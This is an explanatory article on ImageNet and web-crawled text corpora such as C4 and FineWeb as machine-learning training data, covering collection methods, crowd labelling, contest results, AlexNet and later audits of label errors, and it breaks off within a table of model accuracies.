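# ImageNet and Web-Crawl Corpora as AI Training Data: Scale, Provenance and Documentation

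## What training data is and why it came to be taken from the web

Training data is the set of examples that a training program uses to adjust a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, grew largely on two kinds of data from the web, labeled images and text. ImageNet, which researchers at Princeton University presented in 2009, is a collection of photographs, each labeled with what it shows. Web text corpora, which are large collections of text prepared for training or study, came later. The best studied is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which researchers at Google made from one month's output of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has published regular samples of the public web since 2008. Web text now usually makes up the largest share of the training data for large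 language models.

### How a model learns from examples

A computer stores a photograph of a whippet as a grid of numbers that give the strength of each colour at each point. The model combines those numbers with its parameters and outputs a probability for every category on a fixed list. The parameters are random at the start, so with a thousand categories the probability for "whippet" may be about 0.001. The photograph's label gives the correct category, and the training program measures the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that category. The error is about 6.9 when *p* is 0.001, about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and zero when *p* is 1. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the error, and moves every parameter slightly that way. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. Nobody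 writes a description of a whippet for the model, so its ability to recognise one comes from the photographs and their labels. Its mistakes come from them too, for example if some of the dogs labelled as whippets are really greyhounds, or if every whippet is photographed on a lawn.

With text, the input is the beginning of a passage and the right answer is the word that comes next. Given "The ferry to the island leaves at", a language model outputs a probability for each possible next word. If the next word on the page is "noon", the error is −ln of the probability for "noon". The program repeats this for each word that follows, so a page of a thousand words yields nearly a thousand training examples. It adjusts the parameters just as it does for photographs, but nobody has to label the text, because the page already contains every right answer.

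Language researchers turned to the web in large part because they could train models on unlabelled data. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) described the contrast with vision research in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced C4. Vision researchers typically trained first on a large labelled set such as ImageNet, while language researchers could use unlabelled text, which was abundant on the internet. Raffel and colleagues trained their own model, T5, to restore short stretches of text that they had deleted. Unlabelled data still contains the work of the people who wrote the pages. Many of them do not know that they have contributed, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

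Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common way to make the list of possible tokens is byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that most often occurs side by side. The finished list typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers. Barolo explains that language models long miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because their input contained numbers representing chunks of the word rather than separate letters. Different models also split the same word in different places.

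Developers now usually train a model in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses broad data. They then adapt the model to particular uses with smaller, more specific sets of examples. Raffel and colleagues pretrained T5 on C4, then adapted it to summarization, question answering, translation and other tasks. Because they had kept only pages in C4 that their software classed as English, the model had to learn to write German, French and Romanian in the second stage.

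Researchers test what a model has learned on a test set, which is made up of examples that were not in its training set. A benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule, used to compare models. ImageNet served as both training data and benchmark. The organisers of its yearly contest released training images with labels and test images without them, and contestants submitted their models' answers for scoring. Training and test data are harder to keep separate with web text, because researchers publish many benchmarks on the web, where a crawler can copy the questions.

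### From collections that people could look through to web crawls

Caltech 101 shows how researchers made image datasets before ImageNet. *Learning Generative Visual Models from Few Training Examples*, by Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona, describes how they leafed through a Webster's dictionary, picked categories that came with a drawing, and downloaded as many pictures of each as they could find through Google's image search. Two graduate students then sorted through every category and removed images that didn't belong, such as a zebra-patterned shirt among the zebras. The researchers flipped some pictures so that all the motorbikes and aeroplanes faced the same way. The dataset's makers also traced the outline of each object by hand, according to Li, Andreetto and Ranzato's *Caltech 101* (2022), the university's record of the dataset. The collection dates from September 2003 and holds about 9,000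 images, with around 50 in most categories.

That was large for its time, as most earlier work on recognising object categories had used only one or two. Fei-Fei and colleagues wanted models to need less data, and saw it as a problem that some methods needed as many as 10,000 training examples. With a single training image per category, their method scored 71% on average in deciding whether the object was present, where chance would give 50%.

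Caltech 101 therefore also came from the web. In describing how they gathered it, its makers mention a dictionary, a search engine and two students, but they do not mention any photographers. The dataset was still small enough for two people to look at every image.

The first ImageNet contest, in 2010, used 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories, while that year's PASCAL VOC, an established yearly contest in object recognition, used 19,737 images in 20 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) wrote in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that a small group of annotators could no longer do the labelling at that size. ImageNet's makers instead collected candidate images from several search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each image matched its category.

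An earlier dataset, TinyImages, held 80 million thumbnails taken straight from image searches. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, estimated that only 10 to 25% of its images were clean, and judged it less suitable for training and testing general recognition methods. They had people vote on each image in their own dataset, although this checking was the expensive part of their plan. They gave up some control over selection, since search engines determined which pictures were candidates, and some knowledge of who had supplied them. In two smaller collections of the time, LabelMe and Lotus Hill, the images came largely from the datasets' own users and researchers, while ImageNet's came from anywhere on the internet. The people who checked ImageNet's images were thousands of strangers who each saw a small part of the whole.

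With the move to web text, people no longer looked at each item. C4 starts from pages that Common Crawl had fetched for its own purposes and filters them with a short list of rules, such as a minimum number of sentences. Google's researchers chose these rules but not the pages that Common Crawl fetched. Paris (2026) states in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. None of C4's rules depends on whether a page's author was writing for a newspaper, a shop or an anonymous forum.

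As datasets grew, it became impractical for one person to inspect every item. At one second per item, without a break, a person would need two and a half hours to go through Caltech 101, more than five months for the full ImageNet, and more than eleven years for the 365 million documents in C4.

Researchers accepted all this because the web supplied so much usable training data. Raffel and colleagues cite a series of studies in which simply training a larger model on a larger dataset often improved performance. Common Crawl was then producing about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month. Most of it was menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish, but the small part that passed their filtering rules still came to about 750 gigabytes, far more than most datasets then used for pretraining. ImageNet was harder to expand because people had to vote on every additional picture. In 2009 its makers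 hoped to reach around 50 million images within two years, but the collection stands at 14.2 million.

Developers still commonly add hand-picked sources, such as books, scientific papers, encyclopedias and computer code, to the web text. But by Barolo's figures, Common Crawl accounts for 85.3% of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI.

### How large the datasets are

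Training sets for language models now typically contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The same guide says Common Crawl's whole archive has more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens in September 2026. That training set is more than a hundred times the size of C4.

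| Dataset | Date | Content | Size | Sorted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 2003 | Pictures in 101 categories | 9,146 images | Two graduate students |
| ImageNet-21k (full release) | 2011 | Photographs in 21,841 categories | 14,197,122 images | Paid online workers |
| ImageNet-1k (contest subset) | 2012 | Photographs in 1,000 categories | 1,431,167 images, 1,281,167 of them for training | Paid online workers |
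| C4 | Crawl of April 2019 | English web text | About 156 billion tokens, 365 million documents | Software |
| FineWeb | 2024 | English web text | More than 18.5 trillion tokens (as of September 2026) | Software |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | English web text, part of it synthetic | 6.3 trillion tokens | Software |
| HPLT 3.0 | 2025 | Web text in almost 200 languages | About 30 trillion tokens, 29 billion documents | Software |

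The counts for C4 come from *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of six corpora. The count for FineWeb, a corpus from the company Hugging Face, comes from *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The chip company NVIDIA, which made Nemotron-CC, reports that 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic, meaning a language model wrote them. That leaves about 4.4 trillion tokens of text taken directly from web pages.

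Which open corpus is the largest depends on what "open" means. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes its corpus as "likely the largest generally available multilingual collection" of pretraining data. RedPajama-v2, an older web corpus, is about the same size, at roughly 30 trillion tokens by the count in *UltraX* (2026). Both are open in the sense that anyone can download them. In *Common Corpus* (2026), Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues call their collection of about two trillion tokens the largest open dataset, because they count only uncopyrighted or permissively licensed material as open, which rules out the two larger corpora.

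The units in the table cannot be converted into one another. An image has no equivalent in tokens, and comparing bytes is misleading because photographs need more storage than text. ImageNet-21k takes up about 1.3 terabytes, more than C4, only for this reason. Document counts are also a poor comparison because documents vary in length. C4 averages a little over 400 tokens per document and HPLT 3.0 about 1,000, so the ratio of their document counts understates the difference in text. HPLT, the European project behind the larger corpus, also gives the corpus's size as 112 trillion characters. Characters are a more consistent measure than tokens, but they are not equivalent to bytes, since a Latin letter usually takes one byte and a Chinese character three.

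Token counts need the most care because they depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer fitted mainly to English breaks words in other languages into many small pieces. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) introduces a tokenizer built for Somali that is 40.2% more efficient on Somali text than cl100k_base, a general-purpose tokenizer from OpenAI. The same Somali page therefore counts as far more tokens under cl100k_base. Tokenizers usually differ less on English, but two corpora whose published token counts differ by a tenth may well contain the same amount of text.

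### Provenance and documentation

To judge what a model will learn from a dataset, one needs to know the data's provenance, meaning where it came from, who made it, on what terms it was taken and how it changed along the way. Size is the best-known fact about most of these datasets, but it is a poor guide to what a model will learn. Ziems and colleagues contrast the small curated datasets of earlier machine learning with pretraining corpora of trillions of tokens, whose provenance they call "complex, layered, and opaque". Documentation is the description that a dataset's makers publish with it, as prose or as a datasheet, a form with set questions about purpose, contents and collection. Good documentation does not guarantee good provenance. Google's researchers published C4's filtering rules in full, but readers cannot learn from them who wrote the pages or whether the writers would have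 agreed to their use.

Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data means asking what the data contains, where it came from, and who can check. One person with a computer can look through Caltech 101 in an afternoon. Examining C4 takes software and a lot of sampling, but any researcher can download it. The developers of most commercial models keep the detailed composition of their training data private. As Barolo notes, they usually disclose little more than the number of tokens, the main sources and the date collection stopped, so outsiders can't examine the data themselves.

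## How ImageNet was collected, labelled and used

ImageNet's creators published their method along with the images, so outsiders can follow the process from the choice of categories to the votes on each photograph.

### Categories and candidate images

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a dictionary database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling by hand in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one concept, such as "dogsled, dog sled, dog sleigh" (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, *Towards Fairer Datasets*, 2019). WordNet also links synsets into a hierarchy, in which "husky" falls under "working dog", then "dog" and, a few levels up, "mammal". It has about 80,000 noun synsets, and Deng and colleagues hoped to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each.

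ImageNet started from WordNet's synsets, so the meaning of each label was settled in advance. In the ESP game, an earlier labelling project, two players raced to type matching words for the same picture. A player who typed "bank" might have meant a riverbank or a financial institution, and players in a hurry tended to type "bird" rather than "sparrow". WordNet's categories were finer, and by 2009 ImageNet had 147 categories for dogs alone. But WordNet also contains concepts that are hard to photograph, such as "two-year-old horse", and thousands of categories for kinds of people, which later caused problems.

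For each synset, the team sent the synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team added more queries. For example, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", because "dog" and "greyhound" appear in WordNet's definition of a whippet ("small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England") and are names of synsets above "whippet" in the hierarchy. They then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the WordNets in those languages. The ImageNet team's slides for the 2010 contest list "ovejero alemán" and "pastore tedesco" among the queries for a German shepherd.

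After the team removed duplicates, each synset had more than 10,000 candidate images on average, but most did not match the synset. Yang and colleagues explain that search engines could not yet analyse image content accurately and relied mostly on captions and tags. Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image search at around 10%. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would yield about 1,000 good images, the top of the range they wanted for each synset.

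### How the votes worked

Each Mechanical Turk worker saw a set of candidate pictures with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object. The researchers wanted variety, so their instructions encouraged workers to accept pictures in which the object was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

Several people voted independently on each picture because some workers make mistakes or ignore the instructions. The number of votes varied by synset because some are harder to judge than others. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but few people can reliably identify a Burmese cat. In an example from Deng and colleagues, six workers judged whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. They split evenly on one picture, split four to two on another, and agreed only on the third.

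The team measured this difficulty before doing the bulk of the work. For each synset, at least ten workers voted on every picture in a small random sample. From those votes the researchers estimated the probability that a picture was good, given any small combination of yes and no votes. These are their figures for the two cat synsets:

| Votes so far | Probability that the picture is good, "cat" | Probability that the picture is good, "Burmese cat" |
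|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

For the remaining pictures, the system collected votes until the probability reached a fixed threshold. Deng and colleagues do not state the threshold, so this example uses 0.90. A candidate for "cat" reaches 0.85 after one yes vote and 0.97 after two, so it enters the collection after the second vote. A candidate for "Burmese cat" reaches 0.69 after one yes vote, 0.83 after two and 0.90 after three. If the third vote is a no, the probability falls to 0.68 and the picture needs more votes. With a threshold of 0.95, even three yes votes out of three would be too few for a Burmese cat.

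Under this rule, the researchers spent less money on easy synsets and more on hard ones. For some synsets, no image won a majority of votes, which the researchers took as a sign that the concept was hard to illustrate. In 2009, about a fifth of the synsets had very few images, either for this reason or because there were few on the web.

A separate group of people checked pictures from 80 randomly chosen synsets at each level of the hierarchy and judged 99.7% of the pictures correct. The check measured only whether the named object was in the picture, so a photograph could pass and still contain several other objects. Later audits used stricter tests and found many more problems with the labels.

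The researchers also tested whether cleaning the images improved recognition. They took test pictures of 16 kinds of mammal from another dataset, found the 100 most similar pictures in ImageNet for each, and chose the answer by a vote among those pictures' labels. Recognition was better with the cleaned images than with the raw search results. To measure variety, they averaged all the pictures in a synset into one. Pictures of animals in similar poses produce an average with a recognisable shape, while varied pictures produce a grey blur, which compresses into a smaller file. For elephants, okapis, pandas and platypuses, ImageNet's averages made smaller files than those of Caltech 101. By this measure, ImageNet was about as varied as Caltech 256, a successor to Caltech 101 designed to be more varied.

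### The labour and the final count

Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, first tried to do the labelling with students. Li and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, a set of slides from 2017, reconstruct the sum that ended this attempt. It assumed 40,000 synsets with 10,000 candidates each, three people to check every picture, and a speed of two pictures a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

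That would take one person 19 years of nonstop work. The team next considered having software do part of the labelling, but reasoned that a machine-made dataset could only match the best algorithms of the time, which the team wanted to improve on. The third attempt used Mechanical Turk. Li and Deng count 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010.

Li (2013) gives a rounder figure of more than 50,000 workers, who looked at over 160 million images and made over 550 million yes-or-no decisions, or between three and four per image. The finished collection has about 14 million images, so roughly one candidate in eleven was kept, close to the 10% that Deng and colleagues had expected from the search engines.

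At publication in 2009, ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets, all from twelve branches of WordNet such as mammals, vehicles and furniture. By January 2011 it had more than 12 million images in 17,500 categories, according to Li's *ImageNet Spring 2011 Release announcement* (2011). The best-supported final count is 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, which appears in Russakovsky and colleagues and in a University of Central Florida copy of the project's own statistics page. An MXNet software tutorial, *Training Deep Net on 14 Million Images by Using A Single Machine*, gives 14,197,087 images. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012) gives 14,192,122, probably a one-digit error. These differences are too small to matter for training.

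### The contest subset and its error measures

Most researchers have used only a small part of this collection, the 1,000 categories of the yearly contest. For the first contest in 2010, the organisers drew synsets at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. No synset could be an ancestor of another, so "dog" and "whippet" could not both be on the list. In 2011 they replaced 321 categories, partly because contestants now had to mark where the object was, and categories such as "New Zealand beach" have no clear boundary to mark. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, and the list has not changed since.

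The resulting dataset, ImageNet-1k, covers the visual world unevenly. It has 120 breeds of dog, and Deng, Berg and colleagues count only 27 categories of food but 358 of instrument, a WordNet branch that includes tools and devices of every kind. Each category has between 732 and 1,300 training images. The organisers collected another 50,000 images for validation (checking a model during development) and 100,000 for the final test.

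Each test image has one official label, and the contest scored models against it in two main ways. Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the model's most probable category is not the official label. Top-5 error is the share for which the official label is not among the five categories the model names. If a model ranks greyhound first, saluki second and whippet third for a photograph labelled whippet, that counts as an error under top-1 but not under top-5. Random guessing gives a top-5 error of 99.5%.

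The organisers allowed five guesses because they could not afford to label every object in every picture. An image labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a model that names the apple first has not really made a mistake. In the early contests they also tried a third score, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than mistaking a dog for a ship. Russakovsky and colleagues report that all three scores ranked the contestants in the same order, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error.

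| Year | Winning team | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | Convolutional neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional neural networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional neural network | 6.7% |

These are the best results from teams that used only the supplied training images. The categories changed in 2011 and 2012, so the first three rows are not strictly comparable.

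### AlexNet and the reasons for its success

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto competed as team SuperVision, with the network later known as AlexNet. The official results from ImageNet (2012) list its top-5 error as 16.4% using only the supplied images, and 15.3% for a version that also used the full ImageNet release. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had 26.2%. The like-for-like gap is 9.8 points, and the often-quoted gap of nearly 11 points comes from the version that used extra data. With 100,000 test images, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and the ImageNet team's later analysis found that AlexNet beat ISI in nearly all categories.

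ISI and most other contestants first converted each picture into hand-designed measurements that summarised the edges, textures and colours in small patches, then trained a fairly simple classifier on those measurements. AlexNet instead learned its own measurements from the raw colour values. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning they slid small grids of parameters across the picture and so responded to the same pattern wherever it appeared. Three further layers combined the results into probabilities for the 1,000 categories. The network had 60 million parameters and took about a week to train on two graphics processors, which are chips made for video games and can do many simple calculations at once.

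Researchers still disagree about how much of the improvement came from the data, the processors and the network design. Li and Deng argue for the data, describing ImageNet as an attempt to shift the field's attention from models to data and quoting the view that datasets rather than algorithms might limit progress in AI. Krizhevsky and his colleagues put more weight on the depth of their network, which took a lot of computation to train. Graphics processors made that training practical.

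The contest results show that data alone was not enough. Every team had the same 1.28 million training images, but those using hand-designed features still had error rates of around 26%, no better than the previous year's winner. AlexNet's ten-point lead must therefore have come from its network and the computing power behind it. The basic design was not new, as researchers had trained small convolutional networks since the late 1980s, but AlexNet added newer techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the examples. Memorising was a real danger because the network had about 47 parameters for every training image.

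Graphics processors mattered because they shortened training. A convolutional network that Dan Cireşan's group built in 2011 ran 60 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one. At that ratio, AlexNet's week of training would have taken more than a year on an ordinary processor, and its designers needed many training runs to find good settings.

It is harder to say how much worse AlexNet would have been with less data, because the contest did not vary the amount. The entry that used the full ImageNet release improved by only 1.1 points with about eleven times as many images. It also averaged the outputs of seven networks instead of five, so the gain was not purely an effect of data. Russakovsky and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison from a related task, object detection, in which a model must find and outline every object from 200 categories. Models are scored by mean average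 precision, which rises as they find more of the objects and raise fewer false alarms, up to 100% for a perfect model. A University of Amsterdam system from 2013 scored 22.6% with that year's training data and 26.3% with the larger 2014 set. The team's new method scored 32.0% with the 2014 set. The better method thus contributed more than the added data, but the number of training images had grown by only about 15%, compared with more than sixtyfold from PASCAL VOC to ImageNet. Hinton had reportedly considered PASCAL VOC too small for a neural network.

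The evidence best supports the view that AlexNet needed its data, network and processors together, and that assigning each a percentage of the credit would mean little. Its rivals had the same data but no such network, and earlier researchers had similar networks but lacked the data and the processors. Li and Deng's stronger claim, that data was the main constraint, may be right about the years before 2012, when no image dataset of this size existed. It does not explain the further fall in the error rate from 16.4% to 6.7% by 2014, because the training images stayed the same.

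### How well people do

The 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, made so few errors that the organisers wanted a human score for comparison. They built a web page that showed one test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and asked the annotator to choose five categories. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who practised first.

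The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with a top-5 error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second practised on 100 images and labelled 258, with an error of 12.0%, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. Both annotators labelled about one image a minute, though images of difficult dog breeds could take several minutes.

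Later accounts usually give only the first figure. Li and Deng, for example, cite 5.1% as the human error rate without qualification. That figure comes from one well-practised person labelling 1,500 images, and sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The second annotator's figure is uncertain by about four points. A model with an error rate below 5.1% has done better than that person at choosing from a list of 1,000 categories, many of which most people could not name.

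The first annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of errors. Fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, accounted for 37% of the annotator's mistakes and 7% of GoogLeNet's. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, while the annotator made none of these. GoogLeNet also had trouble with drawings, plush toys and photographs with colour filters. A single error rate does not show these differences, and a model that scores better than a person may still fail on pictures that people find easy.

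### Reusing networks trained on ImageNet

A network trained to tell 1,000 categories apart has to learn to detect edges, textures and parts of objects, which are useful for other tasks. Researchers therefore began to pretrain networks on ImageNet-1k and then adapt them to new tasks, a practice called transfer learning. Before adapting a network, they replace its last layer, which produces the 1,000 probabilities, with one made for the new task.

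The 2014 detection contest gives a measure of the benefit, because teams could enter with or without outside data. The University of Amsterdam's best entry without outside data scored the 32.0% mentioned above, and adding the classification images of ImageNet-1k raised the score to 35.4%. A year earlier, a team from the company NEC had gained less from the same step, going from 19.6% to 20.9%. In ImageNet's 2014 results, the top three entries all used its classification data and scored between 40% and 44%, while the best entry without outside data reached 37.2%.

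A gain of one to three points is modest, and the test was an easy one for transfer. The 200 detection categories and most of the detection training images came from ImageNet, so the condition without pretraining already included much of the same material. ImageNet pretraining might help more on a task with few training examples, and less on images unlike web photographs, such as medical scans.

In 2017 Li and Deng observed that most researchers still pretrained on the subset of about one million images and did not use the other 13 million or so. Relatively few had used the WordNet hierarchy, although it had shaped the whole collection. The slides also cite a finding by Chen Sun and colleagues that performance on vision tasks rises by a roughly constant amount each time the training data grows tenfold. By that rule, pretraining on the full set would have improved performance, but each further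 gain of the same size would have required far more labelled images than the last.

The contest ended in 2017. The winning top-5 error had fallen to about 3% the year before, and the organisers handed the remaining tasks to Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. ImageNet (2021) says that the dataset was made to benchmark object recognition "at a time when it barely worked", and that growing demand for downloads had overburdened the old website. In 2026 ImageNet still offers the data free to researchers for non-commercial use, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* accompanies a copy of ImageNet-1k for users who log in and accept the terms. Because so little error is left to remove, the dataset can no longer show much about the best systems. It is still useful for comparison, since anyone with a new network design or training method can run it on the same 1.28 million images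 that AlexNet used and compare the result with those published since 2012.

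## Label errors, pictures of people and changing versions of ImageNet

Researchers have since put the error rate in ImageNet-1k at roughly 6 to 12%, far above the 0.3% in the makers' own check of the collection. One reason is that they checked not only whether the named object was present, but also what else was in the picture and whether another of the 1,000 categories described it better. Nearly all of them used the 50,000 validation images, on which researchers usually report accuracy because the organisers never published the test set's labels.

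### What the yes-or-no question missed

Each ImageNet label came from the search that had retrieved the picture. Mechanical Turk workers voted only to accept or reject that label, without seeing the other categories. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested how this affected the dataset. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each category, and collected plausible labels for each image from the guesses of ten models. New workers narrowed these to a short list. Other workers then saw the whole list at once, picked a label for every distinct object, and said which object was the main one.

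In 2,156 of the images, the workers found objects from two or more categories. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that did not match the official label. For example, a picture labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, may show a soldier whose uniform is far more prominent than his helmet, and "military uniform" is also an ImageNet category. The picture has its label because it turned up in a search for the helmet, and workers asked only whether it contained one would correctly have said yes.

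Tsipras and colleagues also repeated the original yes-or-no question with other labels. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. Even when they saw only one object in a picture, they often accepted several labels for it, sometimes as many as ten. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone who sees a terrier and a plausible breed name will probably say yes. Workers chose far fewer labels when they could compare them side by side. The original vote was therefore good at removing search results with no dog in them, but it often missed dogs of the wrong breed when the two breeds looked similar.

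Models trained on these labels learn patterns in how the images were labelled, as well as how to recognise objects. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "desktop computer". Most pictures in that category also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which have their own categories. A model that picked at random among the valid labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two of the best models at the time matched it 71% of the time. They had most likely learned from the training images which label ImageNet tends to give such a scene.

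### Overlapping categories and repeated pictures

Other errors began with WordNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) examines the category "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as "a cat having a striped coat". The category contains striped house cats, small wild cats from Central and South America, and tigers. Tigers and tabby cats also each have their own category, and most dictionaries count tiger cats as tabbies. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, classed 23.8% of the "tiger cat" training images as tigers. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in that category show ordinary sunglasses, which also have a separate category, "sunglasses".

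The makers collected the validation and test images up to three years after the training images, and the contents of some categories changed in between. The "canoe" training images mostly show canoes, while all 50 validation images show kayaks. In "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires.

Kisel and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that 797 ImageNet validation images are exact copies of training images, and in every case the copies have different labels. This could easily happen if two searches returned the same photograph and the workers accepted both labels. A model that has memorized the training copy's label will get the validation copy wrong. When Kisel and colleagues removed the exact duplicates, the accuracy of one ImageNet-trained network rose from 85.6% to 86.6%.

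### Estimates of the error rate

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set in 2020. Six models proposed labels, and the researchers kept the official label where all six agreed with it. Five people judged each of the remaining 24,889 images, seeing up to eight labels at a time. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images, which were left with no label. They then scored older and newer models on the new labels. Among the less accurate half of the models, each point gained on the official labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the more accurate half, the gain was 0.51 points, so nearly half of the recent progress on the official labels did not carry over to the new ones.

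In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag 5,440 validation images whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions. Five workers then looked at each image, and the researchers counted an error if fewer than three chose the official label. This process confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. That is a lower bound, because nobody checked the images the software had not flagged. But many of the 2,916 were unclear rather than plainly wrong, and the workers agreed on a single better label for only 1,428 of them.

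Workers without expert knowledge can't correct labels that require it. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 specialists to examine the 13,450 validation images of wild animals, and the specialists judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. The worst category was the black-footed ferret, an endangered nocturnal species, with 98% of its pictures mislabeled. Almost all of them show pet ferrets indoors. A photographer could have made such a mistake when captioning the picture, and workers with no training in zoology could have repeated it when they approved the label. More votes would not have helped, since most voters would have made the same mistake.

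Luccioni and Rolnick also found that the choice of animals favours rich countries. Of the 25 bird categories that name a single species, 60% are for species found in the United States, which has 8.4% of the world's bird species.

Kisel and colleagues compared earlier studies that relabelled ImageNet and found that 57.2% of the validation images had been covered by more than one study. The studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the validation set, because they used different interpretations of the vague categories.

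### ReImageNet

The most thorough relabelling so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues presented in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They trained seven annotators, who worked through groups of related categories, typically about seven at a time. Annotators looked through a category's pictures and wrote a definition that fitted them before labelling anything, reversing ImageNet's original order of work. The team also changed misleading category names. For example, the category "ear, spike, capitulum" should contain spikes of grain, but nearly all its pictures show corn.

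For each picture, software suggested outlines of objects and listed 20 likely categories with sample images. The annotators could accept or ignore these suggestions. They drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice at once. At first they had tried to label everything visible, but the labels then depended on how long each person searched for tiny objects. They kept revising the rules as they found cases the rules did not cover.

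Volkov and colleagues are now checking the set a second time, with suggestions from multimodal models, which take both pictures and text as input. In an earlier trial, they reviewed difficult images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators. The annotators adopted the model's answer, in whole or in part, about half the time. The team concludes that people and models together label better than either alone.

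They found that about 12% of the official labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have several valid labels, and 3.8% of the images contain no object from any of the 1,000 categories. They count the 3.8% as part of the 12%, so about 8.3% of the images show an object from one of the categories but have the wrong label. The table lists these two groups separately.

| Study | Validation images examined | Who judged them | Official label wrong | Several valid labels |
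|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | Online workers | Not estimated | 21.6% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | Online workers, after screening by models | 9.1%, plus 6.3% with no accepted label | 14.9% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 flagged out of 50,000 | Online workers | At least 5.8% | Not estimated |
| Luccioni and Rolnick | 13,450 of wild animals | 20 specialists | 12.3% | Not estimated |
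| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Seven trained annotators, with suggestions from models | 8.3%, plus 3.8% with no valid object | 33.3% |

Estimates of the share of images with several valid labels vary most, from 14.9% to 33.3%, because they depend on how small an object must be for annotators to ignore it. Volkov and colleagues say their figure is high because they began by labelling everything.

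They then scored ten models on the official labels and on their own, leaving out the images with no valid object. These are five of the ten:

| Model | Type | Accuracy, official labels | Accuracy, new labels | Accuracy where the official label was wrong* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | Trained on pictures with captions | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
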